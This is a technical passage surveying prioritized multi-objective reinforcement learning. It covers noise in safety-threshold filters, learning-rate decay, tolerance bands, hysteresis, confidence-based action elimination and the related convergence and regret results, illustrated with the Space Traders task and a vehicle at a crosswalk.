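In a second task, Ding and colleagues swapped the time costs of the two legs, which makes ID the best policy, with an average time of 15.5 against 18.7 for DI. MOSS never ended on ID. It ended on DI in 15 of 20 runs with a constant rate and in all 20 with decay. It failed because p includes exploratory episodes. An agent that always flies out by the Indirect route always reaches B, so p should be 1, but occasional exploration of the other routes lowers it. Once p drops below about 0.978, the score for taking the Direct route home, 0.9 × p, falls below 0.88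 and the filter excludes that route. They also tried collecting the statistics in a separate phase, using only the agent's preferred policy, but this version failed too.

### Choosing among whole policies

In the final design, the agent picks one of the nine complete policies at planet A and follows it to the end of the episode. It learns a success estimate and a time estimate for each policy, discards policies whose success estimate is below the threshold, and picks the fastest of the rest. It makes no separate decision at B, so it cannot make the local mistake. With exact estimates it would always choose DI, so any other choice must come from errors in the estimates.

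The design also avoids overestimation bias, because the learning target for a policy uses the estimate for that same policy in the next state and so involves no maximum. Changes in the filter at B don't alter the targets at A either. The remaining noise comes from random outcomes combined with the learning rate. The experiment therefore isolates that noise, but it provides no evidence about overestimation.

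The agent ended on DI in 14 of 20 runs with a constant rate and in all 20 with decay. The journal version adds the same comparison on the other two tasks. With decay, the number of correct runs rose from 13 to 19 on the task with swapped times and from 10 to 20 on the task with three states.

One run with a constant rate shows how large the errors can get. Shortly before episode 10,000, and again around episode 18,000, lucky streaks raised DD's estimated success rate above 0.88, although its true value is 0.81. The agent briefly rated DD the best policy. Lifting the estimate from 0.81 past the threshold would take 46 successes in a row, though a longer stretch with a few failures could also do it. DD is less than two time units faster than DI and fails nearly twice as often. The agent preferred DI for most of the run but never settled, and it finished on TI, whose true success rate of 0.85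 is also below the threshold.

Ding and colleagues do not calculate how often such errors should occur, but the variance formula for a constant learning rate gives a rough answer. At a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate for a policy with a true success rate of 0.90 has a standard deviation of 0.021. If estimates are roughly normally distributed, this one falls below 0.88 about 17 percent of the time. The estimate for a policy with a true success rate of 0.85 rises above 0.88 about 12 percent of the time, and the estimate for one with a rate of 0.81 does so about 0.6 percent of the time.

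These rates also predict the final policies. The agent ends on DI only if DI passes the threshold and TI, IT and DD, which are all faster, do not. (The remaining three policies are too unsafe to matter.) If the estimates are independent, the probability is about 0.83 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.994, or 64 percent. The swapped task has the same success probabilities, so the calculation applies to it too. It predicts that of the 40 runs on these two tasks, about 26 end on the best policy, 9 on one that is too unsafe and 5 on one that is safe but needlessly slow. The actual counts were 27, 7 and 6.

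The match is closer than we should expect from such a rough calculation, because the agent does not try all policies equally often and its time estimates are also noisy. Still, ordinary sampling noise seems enough to explain the failures. The calculation also explains why the agent ends on an unsafe policy more often than on a slow one, even though DI's estimate is the most likely to be on the wrong side of the threshold. Two faster policies lie just below the threshold, and the agent will choose either one as soon as that policy's estimate crosses it.

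Choosing among whole policies works as a diagnosis but not as a general remedy, because the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With three actions, ten states give 59,049 policies and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

### A stable policy may still be the wrong one

The table lists the final policies in all eight comparisons, with 20 runs for each learning-rate setting.

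| Design | Task | Best policy | Constant rate | Decaying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | DI | 13 ID, 4 II, 2 IT, 1 DI | 20 ID |
| Modified rewards | Two states | DI | 10 DI, 5 ID, 2 TI, 1 II, 1 IT, 1 DD | 20 DI |
| Modified rewards | Three states | DI | 14 ID, 2 II, 2 TI, 1 IT, 1 TD | 20 ID |
| MOSS | Original | DI | 15 DI, 3 IT, 2 TI | 20 DI |
| MOSS | Swapped times | ID | 15 DI, 3 IT, 2 TI | 20 DI |
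| Whole policies | Original | DI | 14 DI, 2 ID, 2 TI, 1 II, 1 IT | 20 DI |
| Whole policies | Swapped times | ID | 13 ID, 3 DI, 2 IT, 2 TI | 19 ID, 1 DI |
| Whole policies | Three states | DI | 10 DI, 4 TI, 3 ID, 3 IT | 20 DI |

With decay, the agent ended on the usual policy for its design and task in 159 of 160 runs, but that policy was the best one in only five of the eight comparisons. Decay brings the agent close to the decision that accurate estimates would produce, so it helps when that decision is right but does not correct a faulty decision rule. A designer who saw 20 identical results from the standard algorithm could easily conclude that it had found the best policy.

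However, no run with decay ended on a policy that broke the success requirement, whereas 34 of the 160 runs with a constant rate ended on a policy whose true success is below 0.88. When agents with decay settled on the wrong policy, it still succeeded 90 percent of the time but took a longer trip. If the threshold stands for a safety requirement, meeting it may matter more to the designer than the lost time.

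In the runs that Ding and colleagues plot, the standard algorithm and MOSS stopped switching after about 15,000 episodes, and the version with modified rewards after about 16,000. In the preprint, a whole-policy run settled after about 10,000. By episode 15,000, the learning rate has fallen to 0.0025. Under the variance formula, the estimate for a policy with a true success of 0.90 then falls below the threshold about 3 percent of the time, down from 17 percent.

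Decaying the learning rate still leaves some noise in any training run of limited length. If the rate falls linearly from α to zero over n updates, and v is the variance of the outcomes, the final variance of an estimate is about (v/4) · √(πα/n). An agent that tried the nine policies equally often would update each about 2,200 times. For a true success rate of 0.90, the standard deviation would then be about 0.009, compared with 0.021 without decay, and roughly one run in 50 would still end on the wrong policy. The whole-policy agents ended on the wrong policy in one of their 60 runs with decay.

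A small constant learning rate would be a poor substitute for a decaying one. At 0.001, the noise would be low enough, but an estimate that started at zero would reach only about 0.80 after 2,200 updates, short of its true value of 0.90. A decaying rate lets the agent learn quickly at first and average out the noise later.

### How far the results carry

All of these results come from one family of tasks with two or three states. The task is also demanding, because its best policy is only 0.05 safer than the faster policies that the filter must exclude, so any threshold between them is within 0.025 of at least one. The same noise would do less harm if the gap were wider. Ding and colleagues say that Space Traders is too limited to serve as a benchmark for future work and call for larger tasks with more kinds of randomness. They suspect that the problem went unreported partly because older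 benchmarks were mostly deterministic.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often an agent succeeds. A result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent, and even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a rate as low as 83 percent. The pattern across all the comparisons is much stronger evidence than any single one. With a constant rate, the final policy also depends partly on when training stops, because an agent that is still switching policies at episode 20,000 might have had a different one a few hundred episodes earlier.

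The experiments cover only absolute thresholds. Ding and colleagues did not test tolerance bands, smaller constant rates, or averages over several estimates, so the results don't show whether decay is better than those alternatives. The experiments also did not use neural networks, and decay may not remove the approximation errors that networks add.

The decay schedule suits only tasks that stay the same. Suppose pirates become more common after episode 19,000 and the true success of DI drops from 0.90 to 0.85. By then the learning rate is 0.0005 and still falling. Even if the agent flew DI in every remaining episode, its estimate would move only about 22 percent of the way to the new value and finish near 0.889. The filter would still admit DI, and no later failure could change that because the learning rate would then be zero. The designer also has to fix the length of training in advance,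 because the schedule depends on it.

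## Convergence proofs and the width of the tolerance band

The Space Traders agents filtered actions with an absolute threshold. With a tolerance band of width τ, a good action can still pass the filter when noise makes its estimate slightly too low. A short calculation gives the required width.

### How much error a band can absorb

Suppose every safety estimate in a state is within ε of its true value, and the best action has true value Q*. The highest estimate then lies between Q* − ε and Q* + ε. An action with a gap of g has true value Q* − g, so its estimate lies between Q* − g − ε and Q* − g + ε. Its estimated gap, which is how far its estimate falls below the highest one, is therefore between g − 2ε and g + 2ε.

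The filter is certain to keep the action if g + 2ε ≤ τ and certain to remove it if g − 2ε > τ. Between these limits, the result depends on the errors. Actions that tie for best have a gap of zero, so a band of at least 2ε keeps all of them. With a band of 2ε, the filter is certain to remove an action only if its gap exceeds 4ε, so guaranteeing that it keeps every best action and removes all others requires every nonzero gap to exceed 4ε.

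At the dry crosswalk, braking is the safest action, and the gaps between it and the other actions are 0.02 for slowing down, 0.07 for maintaining speed and 0.18 for accelerating. If errors can reach 0.01, a filter with a band of 0.02 always retains braking and removes both maintaining speed and accelerating. The estimated gap for slowing down can be anywhere from 0 to 0.04, so the filter retains that action only some of the time.

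A designer who wants the filter to allow slowing down but exclude keeping speed needs a band of at least 0.02 + 2ε and less than 0.07 − 2ε, which is possible only if ε is below 0.0125. With the band of 0.03 from the earlier examples, an ε above 0.005 can already push slowing down out of the band. A band of 0.045 would tolerate more than twice as much error, but the designer would have to know the true values to choose it. Even the limit of 0.0125 is hard to meet, because at a constant learning rate of 0.01 the estimate for slowing down has a standard deviation of 0.014.

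These limits describe the worst case, in which two estimates err in opposite directions. Small gaps cause problems even without a filter. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) notes that unbiased noise can then make a single-objective agent's choices unstable, and that the agent collects less useful data.

### The convergence theorem

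Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that prioritized Q-learning with a tolerance band converges to a lexicographically optimal policy. For the vehicle, this is a policy that is as safe as possible and, among equally safe policies, the fastest. The theorem has five conditions:

- The task has finitely many states and actions.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The discount factors are below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
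- For each action in each state, the learning rates meet the standard conditions for convergence, including an infinite sum.
- The tolerance is above zero but below the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, in any state and for any objective.

The agent can meet the condition on learning rates only by trying every action in every state infinitely often. The proof also covers a version with double estimators, as well as SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose targets use the action the agent takes next.

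Learning can still be slow under these conditions. The paper's exploration rule lets the probability of a random action fall to zero as long as the probabilities sum to infinity. For example, the probability could be 1/n on the nth visit to a state. The agent would then take only about ten random actions in its first 20,000 visits to that state, or two or three tries for each of the vehicle's four actions. It would take about 14 in its first million visits.

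The proof takes the objectives in order of priority. Safety ranks first, so its learning targets involve no filter, and its estimates converge by the standard argument for Q-learning. Eventually the errors in these estimates become too small to move any action into or out of the tolerance band. From then on, the set of actions that the safety filter admits in each state stays fixed. The travel-time estimates are then learned over fixed sets of actions, so they converge for the same reason, and the travel-time filter settles too. The same argument applies to each remaining objective.

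The travel-time estimates may be badly wrong when the safety filter settles, because the agent learned them while the admissible set was still changing. The proof puts this disturbance into a separate error term, which disappears once the set stops changing. Since the learning rates have an infinite sum, later updates eventually outweigh everything the agent learned before.

### Ties and unknown gaps

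The condition on the tolerance is flawed because, as printed, it limits the theorem to tasks in which the lower objectives make no difference. If two actions tie exactly, the smallest difference is zero, and the tolerance would have to be both above and below zero. If no actions tie, a band narrower than every difference leaves only one action after the safety filter, so travel time never affects the choice.

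Skalse and colleagues evidently meant to allow ties, because their supplement discusses two actions with equal values. Using the smallest nonzero difference repairs the condition. The induction still works, since the estimates of tied actions eventually come within τ of each other and every worse action eventually falls outside the band.

Even the repaired condition rules out most uses of slack. Braking and slowing down differ by 0.02 in safety, so the tolerance must be below 0.02, and the vehicle brakes. Tercan and Prabhu object that the method needs very small slacks and so allows no sacrifice on the more important objectives. A designer who would accept a slightly less safe crossing to save five seconds gets no guarantee. The theorem is more useful for tasks with exact ties, such as Alcaraz's taxi, whose first objective counts rule violations.

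The designer also has to choose the tolerance without knowing the gaps, because calculating them requires the true values, which the agent is still trying to learn. Skalse and colleagues call the condition quite strong for this reason. The gaps in travel time are even harder to find because they depend on which actions a correct safety filter would admit in later states.

### What a wider band can cost

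Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker result for a tolerance of any size. If the other conditions hold, the agent's long-run loss on safety relative to a lexicographically optimal policy is at most about τ/(1 − γ). The same bound applies to its loss on travel time.

With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. For travel time, that is one second. For safety, where 1 means a certain safe crossing, it allows the agent to go from certain safety to none. With γ = 0.9, the limit would be 0.1.

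The limit is much larger than the tolerance because the vehicle can use the tolerance at every decision. The filter compares actions as if the vehicle will act as safely as possible afterwards, but in the next state the vehicle may again choose an action that is τ worse than the best. Over N decisions without discounting, the losses can add up to Nτ. The supplement gives an example that reaches the limit exactly, a task with one state and two actions whose rewards are τ and 0 at every step. Taking the worse action once loses τ, so it stays inside the band, but taking it forever loses τ/(1 − γ).

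The designer needs a wide band to tolerate noise but a narrow one to limit the safety loss. To guarantee a total safety loss of at most 0.03 with γ = 0.99, the designer needs a tolerance of 0.0003. The agent can then be sure of keeping tied actions only if the errors in its value estimates are below 0.00015. If each estimate were a plain average of independent outcomes with a 96 percent success rate, it would take nearly seven million outcomes per action to bring two standard deviations of the estimate down to that level.

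Planning methods face the same limit on slack even though they have no sampling noise. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) analyses an algorithm that computes a policy from a known model of the task. According to Tercan and Prabhu, the algorithm provably reaches the desired policy only for slacks that are generally too tight to express what a user wants.

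In the maze of Tercan and Prabhu, where reaching the goal ranks above avoiding bad tiles, accumulated slack can keep the agent from the goal even with exact estimates. Let R be the reward for reaching the goal. The agent can get there in two moves through a bad tile or in four moves around it. With γ = 0.99, the tolerance band must be at least 0.0197R wide to allow the detour. Beside the goal, however, the agent can bump into a wall instead of entering, which delays the reward by one move without hurting the second objective. The band must be narrower than 0.01R to exclude that move. No fixed width meets both requirements unless γ is below about 0.62. With the wider band, the agent may bump into the wall forever, because the loss from each bump falls within the band.

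The guarantee does not extend to a third objective. Suppose the vehicle also ranks fuel use below travel time. Strict ranking makes it brake, while a safety band of 0.03 lets it slow down and save five seconds. The first two objectives don't limit how much more fuel slowing down uses than braking, so it could use twice as much or a hundred times as much.

### Actions near the edge of the band

Even with a limit on the loss, the policy may not settle. Skalse and colleagues note that the agent might keep switching forever if an action's true value lies exactly τ below the best. Slowing down at the dry crosswalk is such an action when the tolerance is 0.02. Errors can still push its estimate in and out of the band, however small they become.

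Skalse and colleagues reasonably consider an exact match between the chosen tolerance and the unknown gap unlikely, but an action close to the edge of the band can still keep switching for a very long time. With a band of 0.03, the action of slowing down is 0.01 inside the edge. If the estimates are plain averages, the agent needs about 2,300 outcomes for each action before two standard deviations of the estimated gap shrink to that margin. With a band of 0.021, the margin is 0.001 and the agent needs about 232,000 outcomes for each action, because a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data.

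The supplement mentions rounding the estimates as another way to set a tolerance, but rounding also creates edges between nearby values. Rounding to two decimals treats 0.946 and 0.954 as equal but separates 0.954 from 0.956, so an estimate that fluctuates around 0.955 would keep changing its rank.

Single-objective learning has a similar problem. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes methods in which the learned parameters converge while the policy keeps oscillating, because the parameters lie on a boundary between regions that produce different policies. These methods approximate the values instead of storing them in a table, and the oscillation can occur even in tasks with very few states.

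With SARSA, slack can cause oscillation in another way. Tercan and Prabhu tried a thresholded version and saw the policy oscillate constantly, though they give no figures. In SARSA, unlike in Q-learning, the safety targets depend on the action the vehicle actually takes, which in turn depends on travel time. A change in the travel-time ranking can therefore change the safety estimates, which changes the admissible set and then the travel-time targets. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a tolerance below the smallest gap leaves only the safest actions in the long run.

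### Bands that shrink during training

A tolerance band that starts wide and narrows towards zero could absorb the large early errors without permanently sacrificing value on the higher-priority objective. It has to narrow slowly because, as Skalse and colleagues explain, if the tolerance shrinks faster than the difference between the estimates of two tied actions, the set of admissible actions may stay too small forever.

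The table illustrates this with the probability that the filter wrongly removes one of two equally safe actions that each succeed 96 percent of the time. Each estimate is a plain average of n outcomes, with roughly normal errors.

| Width of the band | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 72% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 0.5/√n | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.2/n^(1/4) | 2% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

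The errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so a band that narrows at the same rate never becomes less likely to exclude one of two tied actions, and a band that narrows faster becomes more likely to do so. The band that narrows most slowly soon keeps both tied actions reliably, but takes a long time to exclude worse ones. Even with exact estimates, it would admit an action that is 0.01 less safe until n reaches 160,000.

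Rawat's test of the 1/n learning rate showed that Q-learning can converge much more slowly than a plain average of outcomes, so a designer cannot simply copy a schedule from this table. Skalse and colleagues expect a tolerance that decreases very slowly to work in practice. They also suggest tying its rate of decrease to how fast the estimates are changing, and conjecture that this could guarantee convergence with high probability. They did not pursue this because it would need extra computation and theory.

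How fast an estimate changes is an unreliable sign of its accuracy. An estimate changes little when its learning rate is small, even if it is far from the true value, and it doesn't change at all while the agent avoids the action. Under a constant learning rate, the estimates never stop changing, so the band might never close. Filters based on confidence intervals avoid part of this problem by basing the band's width on the amount of data behind each estimate.

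There seem to be no published tests of either kind of shrinking band in prioritized Q-learning. The policy-gradient methods of Skalse and colleagues, which adjust a policy directly, use a decaying tolerance, but it limits the loss in a policy's overall performance rather than filtering actions by their Q-estimates. It also has to shrink faster than the slowest learning rate, so results with those methods provide little evidence about how fast an action filter should narrow.

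### Separate limits for entry and exit

Hysteresis is a standard way to stop a controller from switching back and forth. A filter with hysteresis would admit an action when its estimated gap falls to an entry limit and remove it only when the gap rises above a larger exit limit. Between the two limits, the action would keep its current status.

If every estimate is within ε of the truth, an action's estimated gap can vary by at most 4ε. When the entry and exit limits are more than 4ε apart, the action can therefore cross at most one of them and change status at most once. With ε = 0.01, the designer might choose an entry limit of 0.02 and an exit limit of 0.06, which are exactly 4ε apart and so just miss this condition. The estimated gap for slowing down stays between 0 and 0.04, so the filter never removes that action after admitting it. The estimated gap for keeping speed stays between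 0.05 and 0.09, so the filter cannot admit that action.

The designer can choose this spacing without knowing the true gaps, which is an advantage over a single band. But the spacing doesn't ensure that the stable set is correct. An action with a true gap of 0.04 may stay in or out indefinitely, depending on early noise, so two training runs can end with different policies. A strict entry limit also makes it harder for a wrongly excluded action to return, and such exclusions could already last until training ended in the Space Traders runs.

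Engineers also use separate switching limits in other systems. *Eureka* (2026) proposes them for a system that switches between two ways of organizing AI agents, because small errors around a single threshold could make it alternate repeatedly. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) uses them in a flight controller. The tracking error changes at a limited speed and must cross the gap between the limits, so some minimum time must pass between switches. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for a wider class of systems.

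The same reasoning gives only a weak guarantee for Q-learning. When safety outcomes are 0 or 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, one update moves an estimate by at most 0.01, so crossing from 0.02 to 0.06 takes at least four updates. This prevents switching at every step but not chatter over a longer period.

De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) ran the closest experiment in *Hysteresis-Based RL*. They used a neural-network version of Q-learning to train a simulated vehicle to steer around an obstacle. The vehicle learned to pass on one side when it was left of the centre line and on the other when it was right of it. Near the line, noise of 0.1 in the measured position could make it alternate between the two sides and crash. They then trained a separate policy for each side, with overlapping regions, and let the vehicle switch policies only when it moved outside the current policy's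 region. The new controller avoided the obstacle in cases where the original one crashed, and it also worked in their other task, moving a point around a circle to a target. They state that the overlap must be wider than the noise, and their overlap in the obstacle task was at least 0.11.

Both tasks had a single objective, and the noise was in the measured position, not in the learned values. The result supports the general idea of spacing the limits wider than the noise, but there seem to be no published tests of hysteresis in a prioritized filter.

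The similarly named hysteretic Q-learning is a different method and could make a safety filter worse. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) explains that the method uses a lower learning rate for disappointing outcomes than for good ones, which helps agents that learn as a team. If the vehicle gave collisions half the learning rate of safe crossings, the average estimate for keeping speed would rise from 0.91 to about 0.953, above the absolute threshold of 0.95.

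### Behaviour before the estimates converge

A convergence theorem guarantees that, under its conditions, the admissible set changes only a finite number of times, but it does not bound the number of changes or the time of the last one. The agent therefore cannot conclude from a long period without changes that the set has settled. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms learn a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during learning.

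Their own experiments do not test the theorem either. The tabular runs used a constant learning rate of 0.01 and a constant 5 percent of random actions. With a constant learning rate, random outcomes keep disturbing the safety estimates, so the first step of the induction may never be complete.

Other safety filters have the same problem. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) describes a filter that replaces an action when its learned safety value is below a threshold. In theory the threshold should be zero, but the filter loses its guarantee when the learned values have not converged, so the designer raises the threshold by hand until the system behaves safely.

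With several objectives, the delays also compound. Suppose the vehicle learns travel time with a rate of 1/n, and for the first 10,000 visits the safety filter wrongly excludes slowing down. The travel-time target one second before the crosswalk is −31 during those visits and −26 afterwards. The estimate is the average of all the targets so far, so after another 10,000 visits it is still −28.5, and it comes within half a second of the correct value only after 100,000 visits in total. If the travel-time filter settles only then, a third objective that needs an equally large correction will take a million visits.

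## Confidence-based elimination with regret guarantees

A fixed tolerance band has the same width whether the agent has tried an action ten times or ten million times. A confidence interval ties the width to the data. It is a range around a Q-estimate that contains the true value with a chosen probability. For a plain average of n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width, the distance from the average to either end of the range, of

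w = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here δ is the largest allowed probability that the true value lies outside the range. With δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.043 after 1,000 outcomes and 0.014 after 10,000.

### Two opposite filters

Intervals can be used to filter actions in two ways. A permissive filter removes only actions that are surely too unsafe, those whose whole interval is below the threshold. A cautious filter keeps only actions that are surely safe enough, those whose whole interval is at or above the threshold.

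The table shows both applied to the dry crosswalk with the threshold of 0.95. The intervals are invented, and they are wider for the fast actions because the vehicle has tried those less often.

| Action | Estimate | Interval | Permissive filter | Filter without intervals | Cautious filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.87 | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| Keep speed | 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.96 | Keeps | Removes | Removes |
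| Slow down | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 | Keeps | Keeps | Removes |
| Brake | 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

All the estimates are exact, but the vehicle keeps its speed under the permissive filter, slows down under the ordinary one, and brakes under the cautious one.

As long as every interval contains its true value, the permissive filter never wrongly excludes an action, and the cautious filter never wrongly admits one. However, the permissive filter wrongly admits actions more often, and the cautious filter wrongly excludes them more often. Before the vehicle has any data, the permissive filter admits every action, so the vehicle takes the fastest one. The cautious filter admits none, so the designer has to supply a fallback such as braking.

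Both filters approach the correct set as the intervals narrow, but the cautious filter can keep them from narrowing, because the vehicle gathers no data on excluded actions unless it explores outside the filter. Under the permissive filter, the vehicle tries the uncertain actions, which causes some collisions.

Designers who raise a safety threshold by hand until a system behaves well are adding a fixed cautious margin, but the published guarantees for ranked objectives seem to cover only permissive filters.

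### Elimination with one objective

The permissive filter comes from research on single objectives. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, start with the multi-armed bandit, a task with one state in which each action, called an arm, pays a random reward. Their Successive Elimination algorithm tries every remaining arm once per round. After t rounds, it removes each arm whose average is at least 2αₜ below the highest, where

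αₜ = √( ln(c · n · t² / δ) / t )

Here n is the number of arms and c is a constant above 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never removes the best arm and eventually removes every worse one.

This is a shrinking tolerance band, with αₜ in place of the unknown error ε. The logarithm makes the band narrow slightly more slowly than 1/√t, so the chance of an error in round t falls at least as fast as 1/t², and the sum of these chances over all rounds stays below δ.

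With the dry-road safety values, c = 5 and δ = 0.05, the rule would remove the "accelerate" action after about 2,700 tries of each action, "keep speed" after 21,000 and "slow down" after 313,000, assuming the averages match the true values. The data needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the action gap.

For Q-learning, Even-Dar and colleagues keep an upper and a lower estimate for each action, intended to bound its true value. On the kth visit, the agent uses a learning rate of 1/k, adds a bonus to the upper estimate's learning target, and subtracts the same bonus from the lower estimate's target. Each estimate bootstraps from its own maximum in the next state, so uncertainty about later states also widens the interval between them. The agent removes an action once its upper estimate falls below the highest lower estimate in that state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true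 values stay between the two estimates in every state at all times, so the agent never removes an optimal action.

These intervals are wide. After k visits, the bonuses average Vₘₐₓ · √(ln(c · k² · |S| · |A| / δ)/k), where Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible return and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, four actions and a largest return of 1, the average bonus is still 0.054 after 10,000 visits, which is larger than the 0.03 tolerance band in the earlier examples. Any uncertainty from later states adds to this.

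Even-Dar and colleagues tested the method on a queue of data packets, on randomly generated tasks with 20 states and 50 actions, and on a standard car-replacement problem. On the random tasks, it reached the same precision as ordinary Q-learning with 40 to 50 percent fewer samples. On the queue, it chose near-optimal actions more often than an agent with a tuned rate of random exploration, and its results varied less between runs. For the queue, they used a fixed learning rate, started the upper and lower estimates close together, and allowed elimination only after a period of exploration. The results show that elimination can reduce the number of samples needed, but they do not test the guarantee.

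### How ordinary elimination loses the best action

Extending action elimination to several objectives by applying it to the first objective and then repeating it on the second can fail, as *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) shows with three actions and three objectives.

| Action | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
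| a₁ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| a₂ | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| a₃ | 4 | 10 | 1 |

The best action is a₁ because it has the highest value on the first objective. Suppose the estimates are exact but every interval still has a half-width of w = 0.6, so ordinary elimination uses a band of 2w = 1.2. On the first objective, a₂ is 4 below the best and drops out, while a₃ is 1 below and stays. On the second objective, a₁ is 5 below a₃, so the filter removes a₁. Only a₃ remains, although it is worse than a₁ on the first objective and much worse on the third.

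Keeping a₃ at first was correct, because the data could not yet rule it out. The error came at the second objective, where the filter used a₃ as the benchmark for a₁. A permissive filter can therefore wrongly exclude an action on a lower-priority objective because it kept a doubtful one on a higher-priority objective.

### Widening the band

Xue and colleagues prevent this by making the band wider for each lower objective. The width depends on a number λ that limits how much an action can gain on a lower objective for each unit it loses on a higher one. Compared with a₁, a₃ gains 5 on the second objective and loses 1 on the first, so λ must be at least 5. If an action loses on several higher objectives, its gain is compared with the largest of those losses.

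If no estimate is off by more than w, the required width follows in three steps:

1. An action that passes the first filter has an estimate within 2w of the highest, so its true value is at most 4w below that of the best action.
2. By the definition of λ, its true value on the second objective is at most 4λw above that of the best action.
3. Estimation errors can add up to 2w to this difference, so a band of (2 + 4λ)w always keeps the best action.

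An action that passes the second filter can then be up to 4(1 + λ)w worse than the best one on that objective. Repeating the argument gives a band for objective i of

(2 + 4λ + 4λ² + … + 4λⁱ⁻¹) · w

In the example, λ = 5 gives a band of 22w = 13.2 on the second objective, so a₁ stays. The third band is 122w = 73.2, so a₃ also stays until more data narrows the intervals. The first filter removes a₃ once w falls below 0.5. The second filter could remove a₁ only if w were below about 0.23, but by then a₃ has already been removed and can't be compared with a₁.

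This order holds despite estimation errors. In the worst case, a₃ can survive the first filter only while w is at least 0.25, and it can eliminate a₁ at the second filter only when w is below 0.25.

The protection makes the filter much less selective on lower objectives:

| λ | Band, objective 1 | Band, objective 2 | Band, objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2w | 2w | 2w |
| 0.5 | 2w | 4w | 5w |
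| 1 | 2w | 6w | 10w |
| 5 | 2w | 22w | 122w |

When λ = 0, the best action on the first objective is also the best on all the others, so the filter does not need to be widened.

### The staged algorithm

Xue and colleagues use this filter in an algorithm for tasks with K episodes of H steps each. They describe each state-action pair by d numbers, called features, and assume that the rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in these features. The Q-values are then also linear, so the agent can learn about one action from experience with similar ones. Any task with a finite table fits this model if each state-action pair has its own feature, but d then equals the number of entries in the table.

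After each episode, the agent fits the Q-estimates by least squares, working backwards from the last step. It also computes an uncertainty for each action, which depends only on how well past data cover that action's features. In the tabular case, an action tried n times at that step has an uncertainty of 1/√(n + 1). The half-width of the action's confidence interval is this uncertainty times a factor β, which grows with H and √d, and slowly with the number of episodes. The objectives share the same half-width because the agent observes all their rewards at every step.

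At each step, the agent starts with all the actions and works through stages numbered s = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

- If any remaining action has an uncertainty above 2⁻ˢ, the agent takes it.
- If none does, the agent filters the actions on every objective in order, with w = β · 2⁻ˢ, and goes to the next stage.
- Once every remaining action has an uncertainty of at most 1/√K, the agent filters one last time and picks one of the surviving actions at random.

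In the tabular setting, the agent must try each remaining action three times to pass the first stage, 15 times to pass the second and 63 times to pass the third. It stops trying clearly worse actions early and keeps trying those that the wider confidence bands could not rule out.

Even-Dar and colleagues remove an action permanently, whereas this algorithm restores the full set at every step, so an action excluded by an unlucky estimate can return when the estimates change. The final random choice among the surviving actions also helps, because the one with the best travel time is often the least safe.

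### The regret bound

Regret is the total shortfall against the best policy, added up over all episodes. Xue and colleagues measure it separately for each objective and claim that, with high probability, the regret on objective i is at most of the order

(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁱ⁻¹) · d · H² · √K

apart from logarithmic factors. Since the total grows with √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The convergence theorem of Skalse and colleagues gives no such rate.

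The leading factor is 1 for the first objective, so adding lower objectives doesn't weaken the guarantee for safety. For lower objectives, the factor depends on λ. It never exceeds 2 when λ = 0.5, and it equals the objective's position in the ranking when λ = 1. When λ = 5, it is 6 for the second objective and 31 for the third.

The paper contains no experiments. The constants in the proof suggest that the bound is of little use for training runs of realistic length. For a task with two states, three actions, two objectives, two steps per episode and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound for the first objective falls below the largest possible shortfall only after about 90 billion episodes. The filter is also very loose. After a million episodes, its narrowest band is about 0.13 on the first objective, where values range from 0 to 2, and about 1.4 on the second with λ = 5. Constants in such proofs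 are usually pessimistic, so a version with smaller ones might work well, but it would no longer have the guarantee.

The printed proof also seems incomplete in two places. First, it applies an inequality for random errors to next-step estimates the agent computed from the same data, but the inequality requires each error to average zero given everything before it. Even-Dar and colleagues avoid this problem by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the true next-state values, which are fixed numbers. Second, the learning targets contain actions from earlier episodes, some of them exploratory, but the proof treats them as choices of the current policy. A longer argument might repair both steps, possibly with a larger bound.

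### What the designer has to know

The designer has to supply λ before training. If λ is too small, the protection fails. With λ = 1 in the example, the second band is 6w = 3.6, so the filter still removes a₁. If λ is too large, the lower filters remove almost nothing for a long time.

Finding λ is about as hard as finding the action gaps. At the dry crosswalk, slowing down instead of braking saves five seconds but reduces safety by 0.02, so λ is at least 250 seconds per unit of safety. If safety fell by only 0.001, λ would have to be at least 5,000. Pairs of actions that are nearly equal in safety but very different in travel time therefore require the widest bands. Xue and colleagues describe removing this assumption as an open problem.

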